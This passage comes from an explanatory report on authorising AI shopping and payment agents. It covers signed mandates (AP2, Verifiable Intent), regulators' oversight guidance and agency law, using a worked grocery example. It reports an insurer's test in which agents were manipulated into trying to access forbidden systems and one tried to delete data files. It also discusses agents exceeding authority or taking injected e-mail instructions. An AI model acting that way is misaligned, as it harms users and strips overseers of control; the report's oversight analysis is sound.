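In one version of the protocol, the signing key belongs to a credential that an outside issuer, such as a bank, has given the user. In the other, the agent's provider shows her the terms on its own screen and signs on her behalf with its own key. The second version is simpler to build, but the "user's signature" is the provider's statement that she approved. If she disputes a purchase, the provider may have an interest in the outcome, so its signature should count for less than one from her own bank's app.

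Withdrawal is another weak point. The protocol recommends that agents let users manage their active mandates, but the checks it lists for merchants and credential providers don't include whether the user has withdrawn a mandate. If Ana withdrew a mandate on Wednesday and her agent's software failed to delete it, both signatures could still pass the checks on Friday.

### Other records and card-network rules

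Secure Payment Confirmation, a design from the web standards body W3C, also links a signature to payment details. The browser shows the details, the user confirms them, and the bank or other party relying on the confirmation compares the signed data with the transaction it expects. Gervais notes that the specification considers a merchant who gives the bank one amount and the browser another. The comparison would expose this. But the user must confirm the payment at the browser, so this method can't authorise an unattended order overnight.

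*When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) introduced Verifiable Intent as a system that Mastercard had developed with Google to work with AP2. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) describes up to three signed layers. First, a credential provider issues a record, valid for about a year, that ties the user's card to a key on her device. She then signs either a finished purchase, which is valid for about 15 minutes, or a set of limits, which is valid for between 24 hours and 30 days. If she signs limits, the agent adds a signed record of each order, valid for about five minutes.

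These lifetimes are more specific than AP2's advice to keep mandates short-lived. A mandate could cover a month's groceries, but one signed in April couldn't run until the end of June. Mastercard also separates limits that software enforces, such as the amount and the payee, from descriptions such as brand, colour and size, which only provide context. If "blue" appeared only in the description, an agent could buy red shoes and still pass the software's checks.

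Visa has issued rules for companies that provide agent payments. According to a lawyers' summary on Mondaq, a provider must register with Visa, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, apply controls that match what the user delegated, and keep detailed records. Visa can fine participants that break its rules, which no technical specification can do by itself. But even if a provider complies, a customer can still claim that the agent exceeded her instructions.

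Tsipursky describes another proposal, the Human Approval and Presence Specification, as "emerging". It is meant to link proof that a living person took part to that person's approval of a particular action. As described, it concerns interactive approvals. It might help show that Ana was present when she signed her limits, but it couldn't make the agent's later orders her own decisions.

| Record or rule | What the user approves | Can she leave before the purchase? | Status |
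|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | One order, or limits on later orders | Yes | Version 0.2 as of August 2026 |
| Secure Payment Confirmation | One payment | No | W3C Candidate Recommendation Draft |
| Verifiable Intent | One order, or limits on later orders | Yes | Draft version 0.1 as of spring 2026 |
| Visa's rules | An instruction to a registered provider | Yes | Issued for companies in Visa's network |
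| Human Approval and Presence Specification | One particular action | No, on the available description | Emerging proposal |

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards, has received both AP2 and Verifiable Intent as starting points for a shared standard. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair its payments group. This makes it more likely that a shop will eventually need to support only one format.

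There is little evidence yet of how these records work in real shops. Lumar (2026), a vendor that tracks commerce protocols, reported no verified third-party production use of AP2 as of 28 July. The August version of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a related standard for online shopping, lets merchants declare support for AP2 (UCP, *AP2 Mandates*). Such a declaration shows that a shop is prepared to receive mandates, but it isn't evidence that the checks have stopped any bad purchases.

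### Checking Ana's mandate field by field

On Monday, Ana signs a mandate that lets her agent buy from Grocer A until Sunday, with a limit of €65 an order and two orders a week. The shop's name goes into the merchant limit in the Checkout Mandate and the payee limit in the Payment Mandate. The €65 also goes into the Payment Mandate, which defines its price limit in whole cents, so the entry should be 6500. But the documentation's example for this field is 100.50, and a developer who followed it could accidentally give Ana a limit of 65 cents.

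"Two orders a week" is harder to enter. AP2's *Payment Mandate* offers frequencies that include daily, weekly, biweekly and on demand, and an optional maximum number of uses. "Weekly" requires orders to be spaced out to one a week, and the protocol doesn't define whether "biweekly" means twice a week or every two weeks. "On demand" with a maximum of two works here because the mandate ends on Sunday. If it ran for four weeks with a maximum of eight, the agent could place all eight orders in the first week.

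In the table, (a), (b) and (c) are again separate cases. Each order is the first under the mandate, except in the last column, where the agent has already placed two valid orders.

| Field | (a) Repeat order, €60, Grocer A | (b) Order now €66, Grocer A | (c) New order, €20, Grocer B | Third order, €50, Grocer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop: Grocer A | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| Amount: at most €65 | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
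| Uses: at most two | Pass (first) | Pass (first) | Pass (first) | **Fail** (third) |
| Date: by Sunday | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Result | Goes ahead | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The repeat €60 order can now go ahead overnight because the mandate covers it, although Ana's original approval still covers only the first purchase.

The €66 order is €1 over the price limit. That limit is in the Payment Mandate, so Grocer A might not notice, and the credential provider has to refuse the payment token. The agent could then ask Ana to approve €66, or remove something from the basket. It could also split the basket into orders of €40 and €26, which a limit on each order can't prevent, and which would use up her two orders.

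A product list could catch the split. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* lets a user list acceptable products and quantities, and each order must match the whole list. The list can include alternatives, such as red or blue shoes with one pair of socks. But Ana would have to identify every product in advance, which is tedious when her groceries change from week to week. Without a list, her agent could spend €65 on anything Grocer A sells, such as wine.

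Both Grocer B and the credential provider should refuse the €20 order. This improves on the payment rules, which could have let it through without a code. But the mandate works only if someone asks for it, and Ana's agent could use her saved card on an ordinary website that doesn't. To prevent that, she would need to take the card number away from the agent and have the credential provider release a token only after checking each order.

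The third order should fail because the mandate allows only two. The order itself doesn't show that it is the third, so the credential provider has to keep count. The protocol allows an order if the maximum is "greater than or equal to the current occurrences", but this wording doesn't make clear whether the count includes the order under review. If it does, the third order is blocked, but if only earlier orders count, the total is still two and the third order goes through.

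Under another rule, agents are not to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. Read literally, this rule would block even the second order, although the field for repeated use only makes sense if repeats are possible. Depending on how developers interpret version 0.2, Ana's signature could therefore permit one, two or three orders. A signature can protect the number "2" from tampering, but the limit is only consistent if everyone who checks it counts the same way.

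### Terms that Ana did not understand

A signature proves which terms a key signed, but not that the person understood them. This matters especially in AP2 because the agent drafts the mandate, and the protocol doesn't specify how the agent works out what the user wants. Suppose Ana says "get me groceries this week, about €60" and the agent drafts a mandate for two orders of up to €65 each. She may have meant €60 altogether, but every later check will pass, and she could receive €130 worth of food.

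The documentation presents "non-repudiable proof of intent" as a remedy for agents that misunderstand instructions, which is partly right. Once Ana has signed, the agent can't raise the limit without invalidating the signature. However, the signature also protects any errors in the draft. Ana can catch them if she carefully reads the agent's restatement of the task, but the experiment by He and colleagues suggests that people readily trust plans that are plausible but flawed.

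### Terms that software cannot check

One of AP2's examples of an unattended purchase is two concert tickets for no more than $1,000, "close to the main stage". Software can check the price and the number of tickets, but not whether row 20 is close. The agent could list particular seats if the venue had already published them. Otherwise, the user has to either trust the agent's judgment or come back to approve the seats.

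Some important terms never get written down. Mondaq gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight that meets all the user's stated requirements but leaves her one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. Developers could add a field for the minimum connection time, since AP2 allows new kinds of limits if they come with an exact method of checking them. But somebody has to foresee the problem first, and listing everything that could go wrong with a flight might take the user longer than booking it herself.

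### Purchases that add up

Purchases can each comply with their terms but together cost more than the user allowed. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a person who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. After three orders of $70, a fourth for $95 would bring the total to $305. The card would still be valid and the shop would have done nothing wrong.

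AP2 has a budget field for this, which adds each new payment to the earlier ones under the same mandate. Verifiable Intent also has budgets and limits on repetition, according to an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body. But the total includes only the payments in the checker's records. If Ana's mandate allowed cards from two credential providers, each provider might count only the payments it handled, and the agent could spend the full budget twice.

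A budget in one mandate also doesn't limit purchases under another. Suppose Ana signs separate mandates for groceries at €130 a week, household goods at €80 and clothes at €100. Each seems affordable, but together they let her agents spend €310 a week. A limit on the card itself, like the one in the EU's draft payment regulation, would cap the total across all mandates.

EMVCo, which develops technical standards for card payments, has proposed shared "Intent Services" where payment companies could register and retrieve a customer's instructions. This could help two credential providers keep the same count. It would also let more companies see what Ana plans to buy, whereas AP2 tries to show each company only the part it needs.

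## Financial supervisors' guidance and live trials for AI agents

AP2 and Verifiable Intent let a shop or card company check an agent's order against limits the user signed. Somebody still has to choose those limits and decide which payments always need a person's approval. Financial authorities have begun to advise firms on these choices, mostly in non-binding guidance. The binding rules are still the older ones on payments, trading and customers' accounts.

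### The Financial Stability Board's draft

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters, but its decisions are not binding. Its advice on agents first appeared on 10 June 2026 in a consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The draft sets out 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms, whose boards are "strongly encouraged" to refer to them. A bank that ignores the practices may still have to explain itself later, because the law firm Linklaters expects, in *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, that supervisors may come to use them to judge whether firms meet binding duties, such as those on cyber resilience.

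Under the draft, human oversight is meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The first two conditions resemble the European regulators' test for human review, but incentive is a useful addition. An employee whose bonus depends on how many cases she closes may let an agent's mistake through, even if she understands it and has the power to stop it. The FSB suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions.

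The draft describes six common forms of oversight, which give people very different chances to stop an action before it takes effect:

| Form of oversight | What people do | Can they stop an action beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Yes |
| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from software that monitors the AI | Only if the alert comes in time |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | Only in some cases |
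| Human-in-command | Decide how much the AI may do alone, and set its limits | Only by ruling it out in advance |
| Kill switch | Halt or restrict the AI | Only actions that haven't happened yet |
| Contestability | Consider appeals from people affected | No |

Human-in-command is close to a standing approval, and the FSB intends it for highly autonomous systems such as AI agents. The FSB reserves approval of every decision for situations where accuracy matters more than speed, and gives health insurance claims as an example. Cigna's doctors reportedly signed denials of such claims without opening the files, so even the strictest form of oversight can involve very little review.

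For agents, the draft suggests requiring human approval for high-risk actions, steps outside the scope a person originally set, and transactions above a certain value. A value threshold and a scope check catch different mistakes. In the *Bank-World* run described earlier, a manager had approved a transfer of $43,650 and the agent sent $51,800. An approval threshold of $50,000 would have stopped this transfer, but one of $60,000 wouldn't have. A scope check would have stopped it regardless of the threshold, because it was $8,150 more than the manager had approved.

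The FSB also suggests requiring two people to authorise large transactions, or keeping agents out of payment systems so that a person has to execute each payment. Under the second option, an accounts agent could match 300 invoices overnight and prepare the payments for an employee to release in the morning. This saves a lot of work and prevents unattended payments, but the employee may release all 300 after glancing at the total.

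The draft covers this problem, which it calls rubber-stamping. Under the draft, firms should investigate when staff consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, or overrule the agent so often that it may be badly misaligned with what the firm wants. The firm would then need to recheck a sample of the approved payments, or plant some wrong ones.

Another suggestion is to define triggers for switching between forms of oversight as the agent's performance changes. For example, a firm could let its agent pay invoices under €1,000 without human approval as long as monthly checks found no more than one error in 500 payments. If the error rate rose above that, a person would again have to approve every payment. Such triggers are better than the fixed patient counts in Utah's agreement with Doctronic because they can tighten oversight as well as loosen it.

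The draft also recommends recording which tools and databases an agent uses, to detect "scope creep". An agent that only needs one supplier's invoices but starts searching customer records has gone beyond its task, even if every payment it makes is correct. A value threshold would not detect this, because searching records moves no money.

### What changed in the final version

The FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026. It strengthened its advice on agents in response to feedback, growing interest among financial firms and the technology's distinct risks, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters story. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the practices remain voluntary and that firms can adapt them to their size and risks.

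| | June draft | October final report |
|---|---|---|
| When an agent needs approval | For high-risk actions, steps outside its scope, and transactions above a certain value | When it meets clear, risk-based triggers |
| Higher-risk uses | Oversight that suits the risk | More intensive human oversight is critical |
| How firms should regard agents | As "synthetic employees", as their use grows | As systems that don't reason like humans and may interpret goals unexpectedly |

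The final wording is compatible with the draft's value threshold, because an amount of money can be a risk-based trigger. According to Infocom, a Greek technology news site, firms have to define the conditions that trigger approval themselves. Two banks can therefore follow the advice and give their agents very different freedom. One might require approval for any payment to a new supplier, and the other only for payments above €1 million.

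The FSB was right to drop the "synthetic employees" idea, although part of it was sensible. A firm gives each employee her own login, limits what she can access, makes a manager responsible for her and closes her account when she leaves. These controls work for agents too, and the draft separately recommended individual identifiers and minimal permissions for them.

The comparison fails when a manager relies on an employee's common sense. Suppose he asks an assistant to clear all overdue invoices. She will probably leave out the one the company is disputing in court, because she knows why it's overdue. An agent might pay it, since paying an invoice is one way to clear it.

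A good record is also better evidence of how an employee will perform than of how an agent will. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final report's warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, "especially if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts". For example, a bank might approve an agent that reads invoices and prepares payments, and someone might later connect it to the company's e-mail so that it can request missing documents. The agent can then receive instructions from anyone who sends it a message, although neither the model nor the bank's approval has changed. A firm could treat every new tool as a material change and suspend the approval until someone has reviewed the change.

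In an FSB case study reported by DIGIT, testers at a large life insurer found that they could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents weren't allowed to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. The tests show that a firm shouldn't rely on an agent to recognise when it needs approval, because someone who can manipulate its actions may also be able to stop it from asking for approval. The tests covered only one insurer, so they can't show how common such behaviour is.

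### Objections to fixed thresholds

The FSB (2026) lists more than 120 responses to its draft, from banks, card networks, trade associations, consumer groups and individuals. The Global Financial Markets Association, or GFMA (2026), welcomed the consultation, and JPMorganChase described itself as "strongly aligned" with the FSB. Even so, a fixed approval threshold for every firm would be a poor rule. A €50,000 payment is routine for a global bank's treasury but could be the largest a small credit union makes all month. Banks also set different limits for different staff, so a junior employee may be allowed to approve a €5,000 refund but not a €50,000 one.

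The volume of decisions is a harder problem. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets the draft to mean that people can't review every decision agents make as their use grows. It also reports that Derek Waldron, JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, spoke of plans to deploy agents in 2026 that run for hours, but considered longer-running agents not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns. If the approval threshold is so low that an agent must stop every ten minutes, the agent can't work alone for several hours, which is the reason for using it.

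Fixed thresholds also miss harm that comes from a combination of steps. Ramasamy S, who responded as an individual, pointed out that a series of low-risk AI components can produce a high-risk action. Suppose one agent updates suppliers' contact and bank details, and another pays approved invoices to whatever account is on file. Both jobs look routine. But if a fraudster sends the first agent new bank details, the second will pay the fraudster, even though a person approved every invoice.

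The same response proposed "Action Authority Envelopes", which are technically enforced limits on what a system may do by itself. It also argued that human oversight works only if reviewers have enough time to intervene, given the number of cases. Both points fit the evidence from trading and from the experiments with reviewers. An envelope for the two agents would cover the whole process, so that they could not change a supplier's account and pay into it without a person's approval.

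The best reply to these objections is that ordinary software can enforce a fixed threshold but not a general principle. Software can apply "Ask before any payment above €10,000" by checking the amount, whereas "Ask before unusually risky payments" requires a person or a model to judge what is unusual. If the agent makes that judgement itself, it can find reasons not to ask.

A firm can keep this advantage and still meet most of the objections by setting its own limits and using more than one. With only a €10,000 threshold per payment, an agent could make 60 payments of €9,000 in a day and spend €540,000 without asking anyone. Lowering the threshold to €1,000 would send all 60 payments to a person. If the firm instead kept the €10,000 threshold and added a limit of €50,000 a day, the agent could make five payments but would need approval for the sixth, which would bring the total to €54,000.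 The reviewer would then see one request, along with the five earlier payments.

### Four outcomes in Singapore's SAFR paper

With a threshold, an agent either goes ahead or asks. SAFR, a paper published in Singapore in July 2026, sets out four outcomes for an action an agent proposes: execute it, proceed but flag it, pause for a person, or deny it. The paper is design guidance and doesn't replace payments law.

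In an invented example, an agent is about to pay a regular supplier's invoice for S$4,800 at two in the morning. The company has to decide in advance which facts lead to which outcome. If the supplier, account and amount all match an order that an employee approved last week, the system executes the payment. If the invoice includes S$150 for delivery that wasn't in the order, the system makes the payment but flags it, and someone in the accounts department checks the charge in the morning. If the supplier's bank account has changed since the last invoice, the system pauses the payment until an employee has phoned the supplier. If the supplier is on a sanctions list, the system denies the payment, and nobody at the company can approve it.

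More than one rule may apply to the same payment, for example if the invoice includes the delivery charge and also names a new account. The strictest outcome should then apply, because a flag that someone reads hours later doesn't help if the money has already gone to a fraudster.

"Proceed but flag" is the outcome that companies are most likely to misuse, because it sounds like oversight even though a person sees the payment only after it has happened. Doctors in the second phase of Utah's prescription pilot also review prescriptions only afterwards. Later review suits a S$150 delivery charge that the supplier will probably refund if it was a mistake, but not a first payment to an unknown account, since bank transfers in Singapore can arrive within seconds.

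"Pause for a person" works only if the company has decided what happens when nobody answers. For most invoices, waiting a few hours does no harm. But some payments have a deadline, such as a deposit due at midnight, and a company may be tempted to let them through if the employee doesn't respond. It would then be treating her silence as approval for a payment that the system had flagged for her to check.

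A simple request for approval does not automatically block any payment. An employee who approves nearly everything will sooner or later approve something the company should never do. A short list of forbidden payments protects the company from her mistakes as well as the agent's.

### Levels of authority in China

In May 2026, Chinese authorities issued opinions that divide agents' decisions into three groups: those for the user to make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent can make itself. Such opinions normally set policy for officials and industry and don't create penalties of their own.

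These groups concern who decides, whereas SAFR's outcomes concern what happens to an action an agent has already proposed. A company could use both, reserving some decisions entirely for the user, such as whether to take out a loan, and running the others through SAFR's four outcomes. But a rule that a decision "needs authorisation" doesn't by itself settle whether the user can authorise it in advance.

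The payment industry's convention of August 2026 comes closer to addressing that question. It distinguishes assisted payment, payment under preset conditions and payment under generalised conditions. If these terms have their ordinary meaning, assisted payment would describe an agent that fills Ana's basket and leaves her to pay. An instruction to pay Grocer A whenever the weekly basket costs €65 or less would set a preset condition, while "Keep the kitchen stocked and don't spend too much" would set a generalised one.

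This distinction is helpful because people often treat the two kinds of advance approval as one. Ana's bank could check the €65 condition without knowing anything about her or her kitchen, but it couldn't check the second instruction at all, so almost any grocery order would seem to comply. A payment company that accepts generalised conditions should at least add a fixed maximum and an end date, which would turn an open-ended permission into a standing approval with one vague term.

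An industry convention applies only to the companies that have agreed to follow it. If an agent misread a generalised condition and bought €300 of food, the customer's right to a refund would still come from payment law and her contract, not from the name of the payment category.

### FINRA on agents acting without approval

In its 2026 annual oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA listed risks that AI agents pose for brokers. These include agents acting without a person validating and approving their actions, and agents exceeding the user's actual or intended authority. An agent's many steps can also make a result hard to trace. FINRA suggested that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track what agents do, and how to restrict their actions.

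The report creates no new legal requirements, and FINRA didn't set an amount or type of trade that always needs approval. However, FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology a broker uses, and some are much stricter than its advice on agents. For example, if an agent chose shares for a customer without asking her, the rule on discretionary accounts would apply. That rule requires a named individual, so a broker can't comply by naming a software product.

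The broker could name an employee and let her use the agent as a tool. This would satisfy the wording if she made the decisions herself. But if the agent made 400 trades overnight and she first saw them the next morning, the customer's authority would name her even though the agent made the decisions. A prescription that carries the name of a doctor who never saw it raises the same problem.

FINRA's distinction between actual and intended authority is also useful outside brokerage. An agent with the password to a customer's account can sell everything in it, even if the customer intended only that it reinvest her dividends. A firm that checks only whether the password works would not detect that such a sale went beyond what she intended.

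### The UK's review and the GoCardless trial

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set up the Mills Review in January 2026, under Sheldon Mills, to examine how AI could change retail financial services. The Financial Services AI Adoption Plan appeared in July. Neither changes the law, but this work found that payment rules assume a person approves each transaction, which matters a great deal for agents.

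The finding is right about online card payments that need dynamic linking, but less accurate for other payments. British customers have paid bills by standing order and Direct Debit for decades without approving each payment. A standing order fixes both the payee and the amount, while a Direct Debit fixes the payee but lets the amount vary. No ordinary British payment method was designed for an agent that shops around for groceries, because neither the payee nor the amount is known in advance.

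The FCA could therefore approach the problem in stages. Letting a customer authenticate once for an agent's later purchases from one named shop, up to a weekly maximum, would be a fairly small step, because this is not much looser than a Direct Debit. Letting the agent choose the shop as well would be a larger step, because the customer would lose the protection of having picked a business she trusts and her bank would have less information to check the payment against.

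Live trials could show whether these arrangements work. GoCardless, a British company that collects bank payments for businesses and charities, ran one with the FCA. An agent could help with the conversation and the form, but the donor was present to make the final decision and confirm the Direct Debit.

Her confirmation was an interactive approval of a standing arrangement. Once a Direct Debit is in place, the charity collects each payment, so the agent makes no new choice when £10 leaves the donor's account the next month. Under the Direct Debit Guarantee, the charity must also give her notice if the amount or date changes, her bank must refund her if there is an error in the payment, and she can cancel at any time.

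This makes it a sensible first trial, because little can go wrong and someone will fix most of what does. It can help show whether people are willing to set up a payment through an agent, and whether the mandate matches what they said in the conversation. For the same reasons, it provides little evidence about unattended choice, so success with donors who confirmed the charity and the payment wouldn't justify letting an agent pick the charity.

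A donor might tell an agent to give £10 a month to whichever children's charity needs it most, and then leave. The agent would have to choose the charity and might change it later. If it chose one whose work she objected to, the bank could still have collected the right sum under a valid instruction. The Direct Debit Guarantee covers payment errors, and it's far from clear that this choice would count as one.

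To test this, a trial would have to let the agent choose after the donor had left, within a limit that her bank enforced. The researchers could then record how often it chose a charity she would have accepted, how often it tried to exceed the limit, and who paid for its mistakes. They should ask donors which charities they would accept before showing them the agent's choice. Otherwise many donors may agree with it, much as participants in the experiment by He and colleagues trusted flawed plans.

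## Legal arguments over advance approval of agent actions

Suppose the agent gives the donor's £10 to a charity she dislikes, and she wants the money back. A lawyer would ask whether she authorised the gift and, separately, who bears the loss. For some actions, the lawyer would also ask whether a rule required a particular person to make the decision and, if so, whether that person made it.

A yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A doctor who lends a nurse her signing token and tells him to send an opioid prescription has clearly authorised him, but the DEA's rules still require her own signature. People also sometimes have to pay for spending they didn't authorise, for example when an American consumer lends her debit card to a relative who spends more than she allowed.

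### What an agent may do under agency law

Agency law covers people and companies that act for someone else, called the principal. American courts often consult the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of this law by a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Restatement doesn't bind courts, and its definition of agency covers only relationships between persons. Applying it to AI is therefore an argument by analogy, which a judge could reject.

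Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes that the principal wants him to do so. That belief must fit what the principal has said or done. If Ana asks a neighbour on Monday to buy food for her Saturday party, and he hears on Friday that she has cancelled the party, his authority ends even though she never withdrew it, because he should realise that she no longer wants the food.

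Authority also covers steps the principal didn't mention but the task requires. Open Casebook, an online collection of law textbooks, gives the example of a mechanic who agrees to repair a customer's brakes. He doesn't need separate permission to use a half-inch socket, but the job doesn't authorise him to open a laboratory and develop new braking technology.

These unmentioned steps can have serious consequences. In *Dye v. Tamko*, homeowners hired roofers, who ordered and opened packages of shingles with contract terms on the wrapping. The federal appeals court held that the roofers had accepted the terms, including an arbitration clause, on the homeowners' behalf. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) notes that the court cited the Restatement's commentary on necessary and incidental acts. An AI agent that clicks "I accept"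 while buying groceries might bind its user to terms in the same way.

Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that apparent authority depends on what the other party to the deal reasonably believes. That belief must come from something the principal said or did. Suppose a shop has let the neighbour charge food to Ana's account for a year. She tells him to stop but doesn't tell the shop, and he orders another €60 worth. He had no actual authority, but Ana probably owes the shop the €60. She can try to recover it from the neighbour, who had a duty to stay within his authority.

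### Why the law treats software as a tool

A program can't be a legal agent in this sense. Agency requires one person to agree to act for another, under her control and with a duty of loyalty to her. Software has no legal capacity to agree to anything and no money to compensate a user it has harmed. The company that runs the software is a legal person and could be an agent, but it would have to agree to act for the user, not just sell her a program.

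American law handles automated dealings mainly through the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA calls a program an "electronic agent" if it can start an action or respond to one without a person reviewing it. The official commentary calls such a program a tool and says that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for its results.

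The drafters' introduction states that machines bind the people who use them "regardless of whether human review of a particular transaction has occurred". In one of their examples, a carmaker's computer orders parts within preset limits from a supplier's computer, which confirms the order. Ohio's version, in Trellis' *Section 1306.13 Automated transaction contracts terms*, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions. An unattended purchase can therefore be a valid contract in most of the United States.

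It is less clear whom an agent's contract binds. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 9* attributes an electronic record to a person "if it was the act of the person". Any kind of evidence can show this, including evidence that a security procedure worked. UETA leaves the underlying attribution rules to other law. The federal E-SIGN Act similarly requires the electronic agent's action to be "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and TinyFish points out that the statute never defines that phrase.

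The 1999 commentary on UETA's definition of "electronic agent" says that programs might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the term accordingly. But it gives no rule for a program that ignores its user's instructions.

Courts could treat an order placed by an AI agent in two ways. If they treat the agent purely as a tool, its orders are its user's orders, and a shop can hold her to all of them. If they borrow from agency law instead, an order binds the user only if she authorised it or gave the shop reason to think she had. The two approaches can give different results only when the agent doesn't do as she asked.

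The problem with the agency approach is that it depends on what the agent "reasonably believes", and people disagree about whether a language model believes anything. A court could avoid that debate by asking what a sensible human assistant would have understood from the same messages and facts. That test is the most useful part of agency law here, even if the software never becomes a legal agent.

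### The case for approving a class of actions

People have long approved actions in advance by type. The American Law Institute's rule on consent allows this even for conduct that would normally breach an agent's duties, such as buying goods for the principal from a company the agent secretly owns. The principal can consent to a specific transaction, or to transactions of a specified type that she could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. It would be odd if the law allowed this but didn't let her approve routine purchases, such as grocery orders, by type.

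That consent counts only if the agent acts in good faith and discloses the material facts. The same condition would be useful for AI agents. For example, a mandate that lets an agent "choose the best shop" should carry little weight if the provider didn't tell the user that some shops pay the provider a commission.

Limits also make an advance approval easier to check than a review of each order, because a bank can verify that an order is under €65 but not that the person who pressed "approve" thought about it first. The experiments on approval prompts suggest that asking more often doesn't necessarily produce more thought. Someone who spends five minutes setting a weekly limit may exercise more judgement than someone who answers 50 prompts.

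The best reply is that a human delegate offers protections that a spending limit doesn't. The neighbour notices if the party is cancelled, phones Ana if he is unsure, owes her his loyalty and can pay her back if he betrays it. A careless mandate also does more harm than a careless answer to a prompt, because it affects every later order instead of just one.

This reply is a good reason to make a mandate for software tighter than an instruction to a friend, but it doesn't make advance approval invalid. A person can validly accept a risk that she understands and has capped, even if a human assistant would have served her better.

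### The case against stretching an interactive approval

An agent that treats a single click as permission for later actions is much harder to defend. If the approval screen described one order, the user's "yes" is evidence that she wanted that order, but it gives a shop or a court very little evidence about the next one. The provider wrote the screen and could have asked for broader permission. Courts often interpret unclear standard contract terms against the party that drafted them, and there is a good case for treating unclear approval screens the same way.

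The user also couldn't consider facts that didn't exist when she gave approval. Agency law judges authority at the time of the act, so a provider has to show that the earlier approval still fitted the new facts. A record of her click at noon doesn't show that anyone could reasonably think she wanted the purchase made at 3 a.m. the next day.

Some duties also can't be delegated. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent's performance of a nondelegable act doesn't count as the principal's. Other laws determine which acts are nondelegable. The clearest example is a sworn statement of personal knowledge, such as a foreclosure affidavit, because nobody can know something on another person's behalf.

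The wording of the approval makes no difference for these duties. Even if a doctor signed a mandate letting an agent issue opioid prescriptions to ten named patients, with a maximum dose for each, every prescription would still lack the signature that the DEA's rules require. The patients couldn't waive the requirement either, since it also protects the public against the diversion of drugs.

Supporters of flexible approvals can reply that no approval spells out every step. The homeowners in *Dye* didn't tell their roofers to open the packages, but having to ask about each one would have made the job impractical. An agent that treated every unmentioned step as forbidden would be useless for the same reason. Where a duty can't be delegated, lawmakers can decide that judgement at an earlier stage is enough, as Congress did when it let the FDA authorise planned changes to medical devices.

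The reply works for steps that complete the approved act, but not for new acts. If Grocer A adds ten cents for a bag, the agent can't finish Ana's order without paying it. A second basket is a separate order, however similar it looks. Lawmakers can move a required judgement to an earlier stage, but users and providers can't do so on their own.

### Ana's three orders under agency law

European countries' laws on acting for others differ from the American rules, but the American test is useful for examining Ana's orders. The first thing to examine is her single approval of the €60 order, on its own.

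The repeat order is probably unauthorised. Ana has just bought this food, and a sensible assistant wouldn't assume that she wants the same basket again. If she had approved an identical basket every Friday for three months, a repeat on the next Friday would be easier to defend, but the case includes no such history. Grocer A might still be able to hold her to the order, because she gave the agent her card and accepted responsibility for the first purchase. Payment law separately determines whether her bank must refund the payment.

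There is a stronger argument that Ana authorised the order that rose to €66. A neighbour sent to fetch this basket would probably pay the extra €6 rather than come home with nothing. The argument is weaker if the agent could have messaged Ana and waited ten minutes for her reply. Even if she did authorise €66 under agency law, her payment code for €60 would no longer work.

Nothing Ana said or did suggests that she wanted food from Grocer B. Grocer B has never dealt with her and, apart from the agent having her card details, would struggle to show that anything she did led it to believe the agent had her authority. Under the tool approach, however, the order is hers because her software placed it, so the two approaches differ most on the purchase she was least likely to expect.

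Suppose Ana has signed a mandate for Grocer A that allows two orders by Sunday, of up to €65 each. It authorises the repeat order but not the one from Grocer B. The €66 order is now harder to justify than it was without the mandate. When Ana had said nothing about price, it could be argued that she would accept a small rise. Once she has written down €65, a sensible assistant would treat that as her limit. A mandate can therefore remove authority as well as grant it, and a user who wants flexibility should build it into the limit.

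An order can also pass every check and still be unauthorised. Suppose Ana mentions to her agent on Wednesday that she is going away that night for two weeks. An order on Thursday for €60 of fresh food from Grocer A would meet the shop, price, number and date limits, but no sensible assistant would think she wanted it, so by analogy her agent's actual authority has ended.

Grocer A knows nothing about the trip and sees a valid signature, so it could reasonably expect Ana to pay. The same could happen if Ana withdrew the mandate and nobody told the shop. Under the Restatement, the end of actual authority doesn't automatically end apparent authority. Signed mandates widen the gap between the two, because a shop has more reason to rely on a signature than on an agent's word. Letting shops promptly check whether a user has withdrawn a mandate would protect both sides.

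### Amazon v. Perplexity

Ana's mandate gives only her own permission, and Grocer A may not want AI agents in its online shop. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are in court over a similar conflict. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can search for products on Amazon and buy them through the user's account.

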